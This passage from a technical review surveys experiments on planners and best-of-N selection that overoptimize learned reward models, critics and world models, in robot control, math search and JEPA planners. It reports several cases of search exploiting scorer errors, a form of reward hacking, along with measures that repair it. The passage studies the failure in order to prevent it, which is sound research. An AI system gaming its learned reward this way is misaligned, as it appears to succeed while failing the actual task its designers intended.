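On the cheetah task, gentle search against the learned reward model doubled the planner's return without search, but hard search lost most of that gain. With the perfect scorer, going from gentle to hard search raised the return from 884 to 980, so the learned reward model must be responsible for the decline. On the drawer and plate-slide tasks, even gentle search against the learned scorer made results worse. Hard search left the drawer shut in 9 of 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time.

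The hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because its return dropped by 112 between gentle and hard search with the learned scorer but by 179 with the perfect one. In most runs at lower temperatures, the hopper fell over before the end of the episode. A sum over 20 steps leaves out any fall that happens later, a problem that a long-run critic is supposed to solve.

Increasing the number of labels to 2,000 made hard search safe on the drawer task, where it raised the return from 899 to 948, but on plate-slide hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319. On the window task, hard search raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. The noise in the proposals did little damage on that task, and selecting among them with the scorer more than offset it. On the other tasks, the noise lowered the return more, and selection recovered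 only part of the loss.

A stronger optimizer did even worse on the arm. The cross-entropy method samples plans, keeps the best few, samples new ones near those, and repeats. Bakshi and Bose tried a version that also favoured plans on which their reward models disagreed. It was the best planner they tested with the true reward, but with the learned reward its return on plate-slide was 68, and it never moved the plate to the goal. Removing the preference for disagreement didn't prevent the collapse.

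Two checks suggest that the main result doesn't depend on the perfect simulator or on the reward model's inputs. When the planner used a learned model of the robot's dynamics, harder search still lowered the return, from 377 to 255 on the cheetah task and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task. When the reward model received camera images instead of exact positions, hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

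The networks are all small, most settings have only 10 runs, and the researchers provided the human labels themselves. They disclose that they used Anthropic's Claude for the experiment code and the derivations, and that they directed and reviewed its work. Nobody has published a replication yet.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The most accurate labels produced the worst result. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing which was better, and he correctly judged 97.6% of the pairs he felt able to decide. The reward model trained on these labels ranked 97% of the held-out pairs correctly, the highest accuracy of any reward model in the study. Yet at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

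The trouble seems to have come from the 55 pairs that he could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 ties instead, the drawer never opened, even with every remaining pair in the right order. A planner's proposals are all slight variations on one plan, so most of the comparisons it needs are close ones. Labels that cover only the obvious cases teach the scorer little about these. (Human labels weren't always worse. On plate-slide, hard search reached 1,066 with 300 human labels but only 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs.)

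This difficulty may be less serious for a critic trained on observed costs, because two episodes can have different recorded costs, such as 10.1 and 10.3, even when they look so similar that a person could only report a tie. The critic still needs enough data to tell such differences from chance.

With 500 synthetic labels, the drawer scorer ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but Bakshi and Bose found that its ranking of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. If the scores and returns are roughly normal, that means ordering about 52% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. By contrast, the hopper scorer's step-by-step scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data, but its ranking of proposals had a correlation of 0.66 with the true ranking.

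At states along the cloned policy's path, the correlation on the proposals predicted the initial gain from search to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. Once hard search had taken the robot off that path, the scorer was usually even worse at ranking proposals. So a designer has to check a scorer on the plans that the planner actually considers, at the states it reaches. This should apply equally to critics, since it doesn't depend on how far ahead the scorer predicts.

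Bakshi and Bose also examined the scorer's rating of the episode the robot actually carried out. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, this rating rose under hard search while the true return fell, because the arm had moved into a corner of the workspace that was absent from the training data and that the scorer rated highly. With human labels, and on plate-slide, the rating fell along with the true return. In the drawer task with human labels, the arm kept pulling at a point about 10 cm short of the handle. At each step the planner selected a plan with a high predicted return, carried out only its first action, and then selected another plan, so the robot never achieved the predicted returns. Checking for suspiciously high ratings of real episodes would miss this second kind of failure.

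On plate-slide, the plans that the learned scorer favoured were on average better than the other proposals over their own 20 steps, and the harm came only after that horizon. The short horizon can't be the whole explanation, because the perfect scorer did well with the same one, but part of this decline might disappear with a good critic at the end of the plan.

### The curve for planners

Bakshi and Bose measured the KL distance $d$ between the planner's weights and equal weights on all the proposals. On each task, the change in true return over a whole episode lay near a single curve,

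$$\Delta G = a\,d - b\,d^2$$

which has the same shape as the best-of-N curve for language models. It explained between 79% and 99% of the variation, depending on the task. The cheetah's return peaked near $d = 1.2$ and the hopper's near $d = 1.0$. On the drawer and plate-slide tasks $a$ was negative, so the best amount of search was none, and on the window task the return kept rising throughout.

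A peak at a distance of 1.2 allows only mild selection. A planner would reach that distance by spreading its weight evenly over the best 61 of the 256 proposals, and would reach 2.35 by putting all its weight on the top one. Bakshi and Bose acknowledge that the fit mainly summarizes the range they tested. It doesn't explain why performance declines on one task and improves on another.

On the drawer, $a$ grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels and crossed zero at about 1,200 labels. On plate-slide, it was still negative at 2,000. A designer who had tuned the search on the drawer would therefore have been badly misled about plate-slide.

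The true return depended more on how far the planner moved from its proposals than on which weighting rule it used. Bakshi and Bose tested exponential weights and the linear weights with a cutoff that their theorem supports. When the planner moved the same distance, the two rules gave similar returns. The linear rule helped mainly because it kept the planner closer to its proposals.

### What repaired the planner

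Bakshi and Bose tested several remedies at hard search. The first was a *cautious ensemble* of five reward models trained on the same labels, which scored each plan by the average of their scores minus the standard deviation. Another was to choose the temperature by calibration. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the more often the scorer disagrees with these rankings, the less the planner searches. If the scorer does no better than chance, the planner doesn't search at all.

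| Hard search with | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer | Drawer, human labels | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble restored performance on the drawer task with synthetic labels but had little effect elsewhere. Bakshi and Bose think it works when the planner reaches states that the reward models overrate by different amounts. But models trained on the same labels also share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8. This matters because ensembles are a standard precaution for critics too.

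The calibrated temperature was the safest remedy, and the arm succeeded in every run with it. But its returns on the arm tasks never exceeded those of the planner without search or the cloned policy alone. It beat the cloned policy only on the hopper, by 539 to 502. It made the planner safe largely by turning off search, as it did with human labels. That is the right decision with a scorer this poor, but it leaves little reason to have a planner.

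Most of the calibration rankings also came from the true return, which wouldn't be available on a real robot. When one researcher ranked 100 pairs for a reward model trained on his own labels, the rule relied too heavily on the model and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. The drawer opened in every run with the other researcher's rankings. Calibration can't detect a mistake that is in both the rankings and the training labels. Correcting for ties, which made up about 70% of the pairs, also restored success in every run.

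Labels on the planner's own behaviour helped the most. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 pairs from the original data, let the planner search against it, and collected another 250 labels on the resulting episodes. This raised the return at hard search from 504 to 834 with the same total of 500 labels. Adding the cautious ensemble raised it to 975, above the cloned policy's 898 and level with the return from using 2,000 ordinary labels.

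The relabelling result is the study's best evidence for LeCun's side of the argument, because a critic that trains on the costs its agent incurs gets such labels automatically. But Bakshi and Bose tried only one round of relabelling on one task, and the planner had to act on the bad scorer before they could collect the episodes.

### Best-of-N against a long-run critic

The sharpest decline against a real critic appears in *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026). The paper's robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements, called a chunk. For each task, the researchers recorded many attempts by the policy and trained a critic to predict the discounted return from executing a given chunk and then following the policy. The only reward came at the end of an attempt, so the critic had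 to predict whether the robot would eventually succeed.

The critic bootstraps, but its targets use the next chunk the policy actually chose, so they contain no maximum. Kim and colleagues trained ten such networks and froze them. A chunk's score was the mean of their predictions minus half the standard deviation. For best-of-N, the policy drew N chunks, the robot carried out the highest-scoring one, and this repeated until the episode ended.

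They mainly wanted to test a different way of using the critic, and best-of-N was one of their baselines. Best-of-N failed almost completely with a policy called MolmoAct2. An appendix gives the success rates for four groups of tasks, along with the critic's *predicted advantage*, the score of the selected chunk minus the average score of the candidates. The single-sample column comes from their main results.

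| Task group | One sample | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Predicted advantage, N = 4 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 to 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218 to 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 to 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105 to 0.166 |

This looks like overoptimization, and Kim and colleagues describe it that way. The robot used no world model, so wrong predictions of future states can't be the cause. If the critic knew the true return of each chunk under the original policy, choosing the best of several chunks at each step could never do worse on average than taking one at random. The fall below the single-sample column must therefore come from errors in the critic, unless something was wrong with the implementation. Kim and colleagues checked that the selection used the same critic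 as their successful methods, that it favoured high scores, and that the candidates were independent.

The rise in predicted advantage is weaker evidence than the fall in success, because the best of sixteen scores will be further above the average than the best of four for any scorer. For normally distributed scores it would be 1.7 times as far above, and the actual ratios range from 1.6 to 2.0. The critic's best scores therefore rose with N about as much as normally distributed scores would, without the extreme outliers that make heavy-tailed errors dangerous.

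The search was small, too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats the usual formula for best-of-N as an upper limit, which gives a KL distance of at most 0.80 for four candidates and at most 1.35 for sixteen. Best-of-N also can't produce an action that the policy would never have taken, and with four candidates it can make any given kind of chunk at most four times as likely.

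A single choice under that limit could not have raised the failure rate this much. In the unaltered version of the tasks, the robot failed 2.8% of the time without selection. Choosing once per episode among four chunks could have raised this to 11.2% at most, but the failure rate with best-of-4 was 91.8%. The robot chooses a new chunk many times in an episode, and the errors evidently accumulate as each bad choice leads to a less familiar state. The theoretical bounds on a single choice are little help in predicting this accumulation, and experiments on single answers from language models don't test it.

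Kim and colleagues suggest that the critic is reliable only near the behaviour in its training data, and that best-of-N favours unusual chunks that the critic overrates. *GEM* (2026), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, makes the same argument more generally. This explanation is plausible, but the table alone doesn't show that the selected chunks were unusual. Without results for two or three candidates, it is also unclear whether a little selection would have helped.

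The same procedure was nearly harmless for two other policies. With SmolVLA, a smaller model, best-of-N changed the success rate by between −0.4 and +1.4 percentage points on four groups of tasks. With $\pi_{0.5}$, it raised the success rate by 1.6 points. These figures use whichever of 4, 8 and 16 candidates worked best in each group (it was never 16), so they slightly overstate the method's performance. It is unclear why MolmoAct2 was so different. One possible reason is that it rarely failed in the unaltered tasks, so recordings of its attempts might contain few examples of bad chunks.

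*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found no overoptimization with up to 32 candidate actions. In four single-task runs with three random seeds each, the robot chose among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates by a learned critic's score. Success roughly rose with the number of candidates on every task. On average it was highest at 32, the largest number tested, but only marginally higher than at 8 or 16. These critics remained useful under more selection than the one that ruined MolmoAct2's performance. Using 32 candidates took three and a half times as long as drawing a single action, so there was little practical reason to search for the point where success would decline.

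Bakshi and Bose's best-of-N test suggests that scorer quality can explain such opposite results. They had a learned verifier choose among noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With 500 training pairs, the best of 16 earned a much lower return than a single noisy action (530 against 755 on the drawer and 375 against 878 on plate-slide). With 2,000 pairs, selection beat the single action at every N they tried.

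### Search guided by a value model in mathematics

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a long-run critic with language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. The critic, called an *outcome value model*, estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. It learned from the outcomes of complete solutions, without bootstrapping. They also tested a process reward model, which only judges whether the steps so far are correct.

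In both cases the model ran a beam search. At each step it generated several continuations of each partial solution and kept only those with the highest scores. Yu and colleagues compared this with *repeated sampling*, in which the model wrote the same number of complete solutions independently. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct.

Search guided by the value model beat repeated sampling when few solutions were sampled, but fell behind as the number grew. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated sampling overtook it at four solutions and was about 20 percentage points better at 32. The gap was wider on harder problems. For one of the two language models, search with 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest level and 24 on the hardest. When the training data contained no problems as difficult as the hardest level, search trailed by 33 points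 on that level.

Losing to repeated sampling is a much weaker finding than an absolute decline. The search solved more problems as it produced more solutions, so by this measure extra computation still helped, though less than it would have with repeated sampling. The measure also favours variety. Thirty-two independent attempts are likely to try several approaches, while a search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions may end up with many versions of the same one. The search could therefore lose this comparison even if its critic's errors were modest and harmless.

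Two further measurements come closer to overoptimization. Yu and colleagues kept the number of finished solutions at eight and increased the selection pressure by giving the value model more candidates to choose from at each step. The results did not improve and sometimes got worse. They also looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number grew, more problems had at least one promising candidate, but the chance that the value model would keep one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. In 77–89% of failed searches, the value model had discarded every promising path at some step.

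Yu and colleagues got better results by choosing candidates more randomly. Instead of keeping the top eight out of 64, they drew eight at random, with a bias towards high scores. The value model learned to predict probabilities between 0 and 1, so their highest temperature, 10, gives a candidate scored 1 only about 1.1 times the weight of one scored 0. This nearly uniform choice kept a promising path more often than strict ranking did, by 11 percentage points on the hardest unfamiliar problems and by 1.6 on GSM8K, a set of easier ones. Variety probably accounts for part of the advantage, because eight random candidates are less likely than the top eight to share a mistake.

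Completing a partial solution once and scoring the result also beat the value model's direct estimate, by 1.7 to 6 points. The same network produced both scores, but it had less of the future to predict when the solution was complete. Planners simulate further before applying a critic for the same reason.

On MATH, the process reward model fell further behind repeated sampling than the value model did at every level of difficulty, but on GSM8K the value model fell further behind. Yu and colleagues also note that the reward model's training data were noisy, so their experiment can't show which kind of scorer is inherently more robust.

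### Tree search against learned values

Reinforcement learning researchers raised the possibility that too much planning could hurt an agent before anyone had measured overoptimization curves for language models. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, an agent that learns a world model, a value function and a policy, and combines them in Monte Carlo tree search. They varied the number of simulated futures per decision in eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go and several tasks with simulated robots.

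Hamrick and colleagues found that more simulations during training helped overall, but too many weakened the final policy in many tasks. The critic keeps learning during training, and the search affects both its data and its targets, so this result doesn't test a fixed scorer. Their tests on finished agents are more relevant. With up to 625 simulations per decision, compared with a normal budget of 50 or less in most tasks, the median return was 4.7 percentage points lower than usual. They suspected that the cause was errors building up in the world model. When they gave the agents the true simulator instead, extra search improved results by a median of about 2 points, so the value function seemed to remain reliable under that kind of search.

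It held up much worse under breadth-first search, which tries every action rather than favoring those the policy considers likely. Any amount of this search sharply reduced performance, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, there are five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the resulting state with the highest value. The agent did much worse this way than by following its policy without any search.

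Since the simulator was exact, Hamrick and colleagues attribute the failure to the value function, which is likely to be wrong about states that the policy seldom visits. This explanation closely matches Byrnes's concern. It also suggests that a good policy protects an agent from its critic's errors by keeping the search to states the policy often visits.

That protection had limits in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a small number of mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. With the learned world model, the return dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations, while with the true simulator it began to fall only at 3,125. They interpreted the later decline as a sign of errors in the value function and the policy. That interpretation isn't certain, because the work on lookahead pathology found that Monte Carlo tree search can get worse with more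 simulations even when its evaluations are perfect. Still, errors in the world model did damage at a small fraction of the search needed to expose any other weakness.

By contrast, *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), the online version of a 1996 paper by Tesauro and Galperin, describes a backgammon program that simulated many games after each possible move and averaged the outcomes. This potentially removed 80% or more of the losses due to the original player's mistakes. In some cases, the program's decisions were only slightly worse when it stopped the simulated games early and used a neural network's biased estimate of the outcome.

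Averaging may partly explain why tree search works despite imperfect values. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) measured the error in MuZero's value estimates at increasing search depths. In Go, individual estimates became less accurate with depth, but averages over several depths were much more accurate, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In the board game Gomoku, the error levelled off. These results measure the accuracy of the values, not how well the agent played with different amounts of search. They suggest that the rule for combining values matters, since errors don't cancel in this way when an agent acts on the single highest estimate.

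Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a similar failure with a learned world model in place of a critic. They trained a model of a lunar landing game on 40,000 episodes, then searched for a policy that would do well in the model. Larger policy networks scored better in the model, but performance in the real game fell once the network had more than about 250 hidden units.

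They also prove that a planner's lost return is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from considering only a limited set of policies, which shrinks as the set grows. The second is twice the largest error in the predicted return of any policy in the set, which stays the same or increases as the set grows. The proof uses only the world model's predicted returns, so the same bound holds for a planner that ranks policies with a critic.

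## Experiments with planners inside latent world models

LeCun's agent would plan inside a learned state space, and some working systems now do this in simulation. They use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), in which an encoder turns a camera image into a vector, called a latent state, and a predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. The predictor learns to match the next image's latent state rather than its pixels, so it can ignore visual details that are hard to predict.

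Most of these planners have no trained critic. They receive a picture of the goal, and the predicted cost of an action sequence $a$ is the distance between its predicted final state and the encoded goal:

$$C(a) = \lVert \hat z_T(a) - z_g \rVert^2$$

A gradient planner starts from random actions, runs the predictor $T$ times to get $\hat z_T$, adjusts the actions by backpropagation to lower $C$, and repeats. A sampling planner needs only the value of $C$. One example is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which scores a few hundred action sequences per round and samples new ones near the best, often for 30 rounds. The world model stays fixed during planning.

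### Gradient search against a frozen world model

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures how real outcomes change as gradient search continues. Its main test uses a simulated four-legged robot that sees its maze from above. The robot's planner, H-JEPA, has three levels. The upper two choose subgoals, and the lowest chooses movements to reach them. At 720 planning points, the researchers took the planner's movements after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps and carried them out for up to ten time steps, resetting the simulator to the same state before each test. They then encoded the image the robot saw and measured the encoding's squared distance from the subgoal.

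This executed error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, optimistic error grew from 8.6 to 16.7. By the end, the world model predicted an error of about 6.7, less than a third of the real one. The last 60 steps reversed about a quarter of the earlier improvement, but 90 steps of search still did better than none.

The cost in this experiment was a distance to a goal. Despite the paper's title, the experiment had no trained critic, and computing the cost required no forecast of what happens after the plan ends. The optimistic error therefore came from the world model, which predicted the wrong final state.

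Liu and colleagues explain the stall by splitting the gradient in two. Let $\epsilon(a)$ be the optimistic error on plan $a$, so that $C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$. The direction in which the planner moves is then

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}} = \nabla\epsilon - \nabla C_{\text{true}}$$

The first term makes the prediction more optimistic and the second improves the plan. For a small, plain gradient step, the true cost changes in proportion to

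$$-\lVert\nabla C_{\text{true}}\rVert^2 + \nabla C_{\text{true}}\cdot\nabla\epsilon$$

So the step does real harm only if the error's gradient points strongly enough towards worse plans. If that gradient is unrelated to the gradient of the true cost, the two will usually be almost at right angles when a plan has many action values. Following the error then wastes effort without making the plan much worse, which may be why the robot's results levelled off.

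A small error in predicted cost can cause a large error in its gradient. Suppose the true cost falls by 1 for each unit of some action $a$, and the model underestimates the cost by $0.1\sin(100a)$. The error never exceeds 0.1, but its slope reaches 10, ten times that of the true cost, so a gradient planner soon gets stuck in a local minimum of the predicted cost. The same model would still correctly rank any two plans whose true costs differ by more than 0.2.

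The researchers tested this difference between ranking and improving plans at 300 saved states. From each state, they executed eight plans from each of three sources: the planner's own gradient search, recordings in the training data, and a network trained to propose actions for a given start and goal.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation, predicted and executed error | Model picks the best of eight (chance 12.5%) | Executed error of its pick | Mean optimistic error |
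|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded plans | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked recorded plans fairly well but couldn't rank the outputs of its own search (correlation −0.03). This may be partly because gradient search had already pushed the predicted cost of all eight plans very low, leaving little to rank if they are about equally good in reality. The search outputs were better plans than the recordings, even though the model underestimated their cost by much more. Bakshi and Bose found that search starts to hurt once this kind of correlation turns negative. By analogy, −0.03 fits a plateau in plan quality better than a collapse, although their formula doesn't cover gradient steps.

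Search still helped a lot when it used the world model only to choose among learned proposals. On the original 720 states, picking the best of 100 proposals, with no gradient steps, gave an executed error of 20.2, lower than gradient search reached at any step count. On complete maze tasks with three separately trained world models, a single proposal succeeded 44.7% of the time, the original gradient planner 67.6% and selection among proposals 78.7%. Five gradient steps on each proposal, with a penalty for moving far from it, raised success to 89.1%.

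Taking more than two gradient steps brought no further benefit. In a test on one world model, success rose from 84.0% without refinement to 94.7% after two steps, then fell to 91.3% after ten and 90.7% after twenty. The drop from two steps to twenty is six episodes in 150, which could be chance. Giving the original planner five times as many random starting plans at the lowest level didn't help either (70.0% success, against 72.0% without the extra plans).

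Gradient steps may have hurt performance more on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. With a two-level world model, a single proposal solved every episode, while the version with five gradient steps solved 92%. That version also chose from a smaller pool than the selection-only version, but pool size is unlikely to matter much when one proposal is enough. In the maze, failed runs of the original planner were more than twice as likely as successful ones to set subgoals corresponding to positions inside walls (2.34% against 0.89%).

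*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) attributes such failures to training data. World models usually learn from expert trajectories, but nothing keeps a gradient planner near expert behavior, and small prediction errors accumulate as it runs the model forward. The paper addresses this by training the world model on the actual outcomes of the planner's action sequences, much as an agent gets new targets for its critic by acting.

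### Sampling doesn't avoid the problem

Sampling planners still select for low predicted cost, even though they don't follow the error's gradient. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) executed CEM's plan after each round of search. On both tasks it reports, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost stopped falling or rose. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of the bad plans. These planners also had no trained critic, so the results are further evidence about world models rather than critics.

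In a related test, *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared a search of 5 rounds of 64 samples with one of 30 rounds of 300. It executed 64 candidates at a time and measured how far the top-scored candidate fell short of the best one, relative to the rest of the set. For one type of world model, this shortfall was larger among candidates from the last round than among those from the first on all four tasks. It rose from 0.34 to 0.94 on a set of robot-arm tasks, but only from 0.37 to 0.38 in a room with a wall. Again, late candidates resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank even without exploitation.

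Testing a world model on plans that haven't been optimized isn't enough to show how well a planner will do with it. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) drew 64 action sequences from CEM's starting distribution in each of 30 scenes and ran them in the simulator. The rank correlation between predicted costs and real outcomes was −0.02 for an ordinary model and 0.84 for an improved one. A simplified version of the improved model did even better on this test, but planning with it succeeded 7.8 percentage points less often than with the full version. The paper suggests that one part of the full training method may make the costs slightly less faithful but the predictions more useful to CEM over a long plan, though its data don't establish this.

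### Planners with a learned value

Some JEPA planners use a long-run critic. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the discounted number of steps between them. The encoder learns by bootstrapping, with a cost of 1 for every step before the goal. The loss gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data, so the critic estimates what good behavior could achieve rather than the average outcome.

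The agent had to go through a door in a wall or find its way through a maze. The table gives success rates on 200 walls per setting and 80 mazes. A quasi-distance is a distance that can differ between the way there and the way back.

| What shapes the latent distance | Wall, small actions | Wall, large actions | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Learned value | 63% | 94% | 49% |
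| Learned value, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Quasi-distance, trained jointly with prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The learned value helped when it took the form of a quasi-distance and the encoder was trained on it alone, although in the maze task this meant solving only about seven more mazes. Destrade and colleagues tested only one setting of the MPPI sampling planner, with 2,000 initial samples, so their results show that the critic was useful at that search budget but not whether more search would have exploited its errors.

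The critic is probably accurate for states near the goal but less so for distant ones, partly because the training data contain few examples of any particular state and goal that are far apart. Discounting also weakens the signal as distance grows. At $n$ steps from the goal, the discounted cost is $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, so moving one step closer lowers it by $\gamma^{n-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, that is 0.83 at ten steps but only 0.14 at a hundred. An error of 0.2 could therefore hide a step of progress at a hundred steps but not at ten.

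*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared latent distance with a separate, bootstrapped critic inside the same frozen world models. Sommer and Schilling also trained their own planner, RP1, a small network that takes the current plan, the critic's value and its gradient, and outputs a revised plan. It repeats this eight times. The table shows success rates for one of the two world models, LeWorldModel. Each pair of figures gives the planner's result with latent distance first, then with the critic. "Gradient" means gradient search with the Adam optimizer.

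| Task | CEM | MPPI | Gradient | RP1 (critic only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0 → 100.0 | 70.7 → 95.3 | 94.7 → 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Two rooms, 100 steps | 13.3 → 73.0 | 20.0 → 68.0 | 24.0 → 68.0 | 99.3 |
| Two-joint arm, loose tolerance | 98.7 → 88.0 | 90.0 → 89.0 | 94.0 → 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Two-joint arm, tight tolerance | 80.3 → 63.3 | 69.3 → 70.3 | 66.0 → 71.7 | 95.3 |
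| Cube, 25 steps | 74.0 → 80.0 | 56.7 → 67.0 | 74.0 → 77.3 | 92.7 |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0 → 77.7 | 46.0 → 58.3 | 57.3 → 70.7 | 85.3 |

(Doing nothing succeeds on 56% of the shorter cube tasks and 45% of the longer ones, so the differences there are larger than they look.)

The critic helped most in the two rooms, where a state just across the wall is close in a straight line but many steps away. Sommer and Schilling conclude that a learned critic resolves failures that more search does not. They also argue that even a perfect world model can have a misleading latent distance, which no amount of search would fix. Multiplying every latent state by an invertible matrix and adjusting the predictor to match leaves its predictions exactly as accurate, but can reverse which of two goals is closer.

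The experiments don't directly test the claim about search, because they varied only the number of RP1's revisions. The other planners ran at budgets from earlier work, which were 9,000 simulated plans per decision for CEM and MPPI and 3,000 for gradient search. RP1's success improved up to eight revisions and did not noticeably change beyond that. The critic didn't always help. With the second world model and goals 100 steps away in the two rooms, CEM succeeded 52.0% of the time with latent distance and 49.3% with the critic.

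The arm results come closest to suggesting that search exploited a critic. At both tolerances and with both world models, CEM was the best of the three standard planners when it used latent distance and the worst when it used the critic. One would expect this if CEM were the strongest optimizer and the critic had errors to exploit. But RP1 did very well with the critic, so the critic was informative enough for at least one planner. RP1 also had an advantage because the researchers chose among 36 saved combinations of planner and critic by their real success on separate simulator episodes, which would tend to exclude combinations that exploited errors. Without measurements of CEM at several budgets, overoptimization remains only a plausible explanation.

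Sommer and Schilling found clearer exploitation of the world model. In some of RP1's failures on the cube task, the gripper missed the cube, but LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. They collected episodes with the trained planner, retrained the world model on these episodes and the original data, and then retrained the planner. This reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it. At 25 steps, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other world model.

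A learned cost can also rank finished behavior well but guide search poorly. *Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a cost on whole trajectories by comparing expert ones with altered or failed ones, which makes it closer to a reward model than to a long-run critic. In pairs of successful and failed runs with similar final distances to the goal, the learned cost rated the successful run as better 83–94% of the time, depending on the task. Yet planning with this cost alone succeeded 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 89.0% for distance to the goal and 93.5% for the two together. The CEM budget was fixed, so the lower success rate may be due to the cost not capturing part of the task rather than to too much search.

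### A case where gradients and sampling were equally optimistic

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for exploitation by a gradient-based planner and found none beyond what sampling produced. The planner uses a JEPA world model, a learned reward function and a bootstrapped critic that estimates the value of the final state. It repeatedly solves a simpler approximation of the planning problem that is accurate near the current plan, then moves to the solution. The task is to drive a simulated robot to a series of goals without touching hazards, and an episode ends at the first contact.

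For each plan, Younger compared the predicted return, including the critic's value, with the discounted return the robot then received. Every planner overestimated the return, by an average of 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans, 2.20 to 2.44 for 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30. The gradient planner that started from a sampled plan was within the sampling planners' range at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30. These errors are large, since on the easier task this planner earned an average of only 1.30 per episode with ten-step plans. Younger attributes them to the critic's training loss, which favors the better outcomes in the data.

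If the critic is about equally optimistic about every plan, more search should do little harm, and the sampling results are mostly consistent with this. With 128 times as many samples, MPPI's return on the easier task rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while CEM's fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The share of CEM episodes that ended in a contact rose from 18% to 26%, but this is a difference of only about ten episodes in 120 and may be chance. On the harder task, both planners got higher returns with the larger budget, and contacts changed little.

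This is good evidence against the idea that gradient planners always exploit a critic far more than samplers do, but weaker evidence that the critic is safe to search against. The actions have only two dimensions, and most of the world models limit how sharply their outputs can change, which should smooth out the ripples that mislead gradient planners. The comparison also leaves out the last 299 steps of each episode. About two thirds of contacts happen in the first 300 steps, so many of the episodes that went wrong contribute little or nothing to the measured optimism.

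### How to tell critic error from world-model error

A prediction that combines a world model with a critic can be wrong because of either, and the final result doesn't show which. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a planner that simulates $H$ steps and then evaluates the outcome, with rewards between 0 and 1, loses at most

$$2\big(\min\{1, H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\} + \varepsilon_{\text{eval}}\big)$$

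compared with the best choice, where $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the one-step simulation error and $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ the evaluator's error. The paper also gives an example in which a perfect evaluator doesn't help. Two candidates succeed 80% and 30% of the time, but the records of their runs contain ten bits about progress for every bit about success, and the progress bits look much better for the worse candidate. A simple world model that fits all the bits with one number per candidate predicts success rates of about 16% and 85%, so the planner always picks the wrong one.

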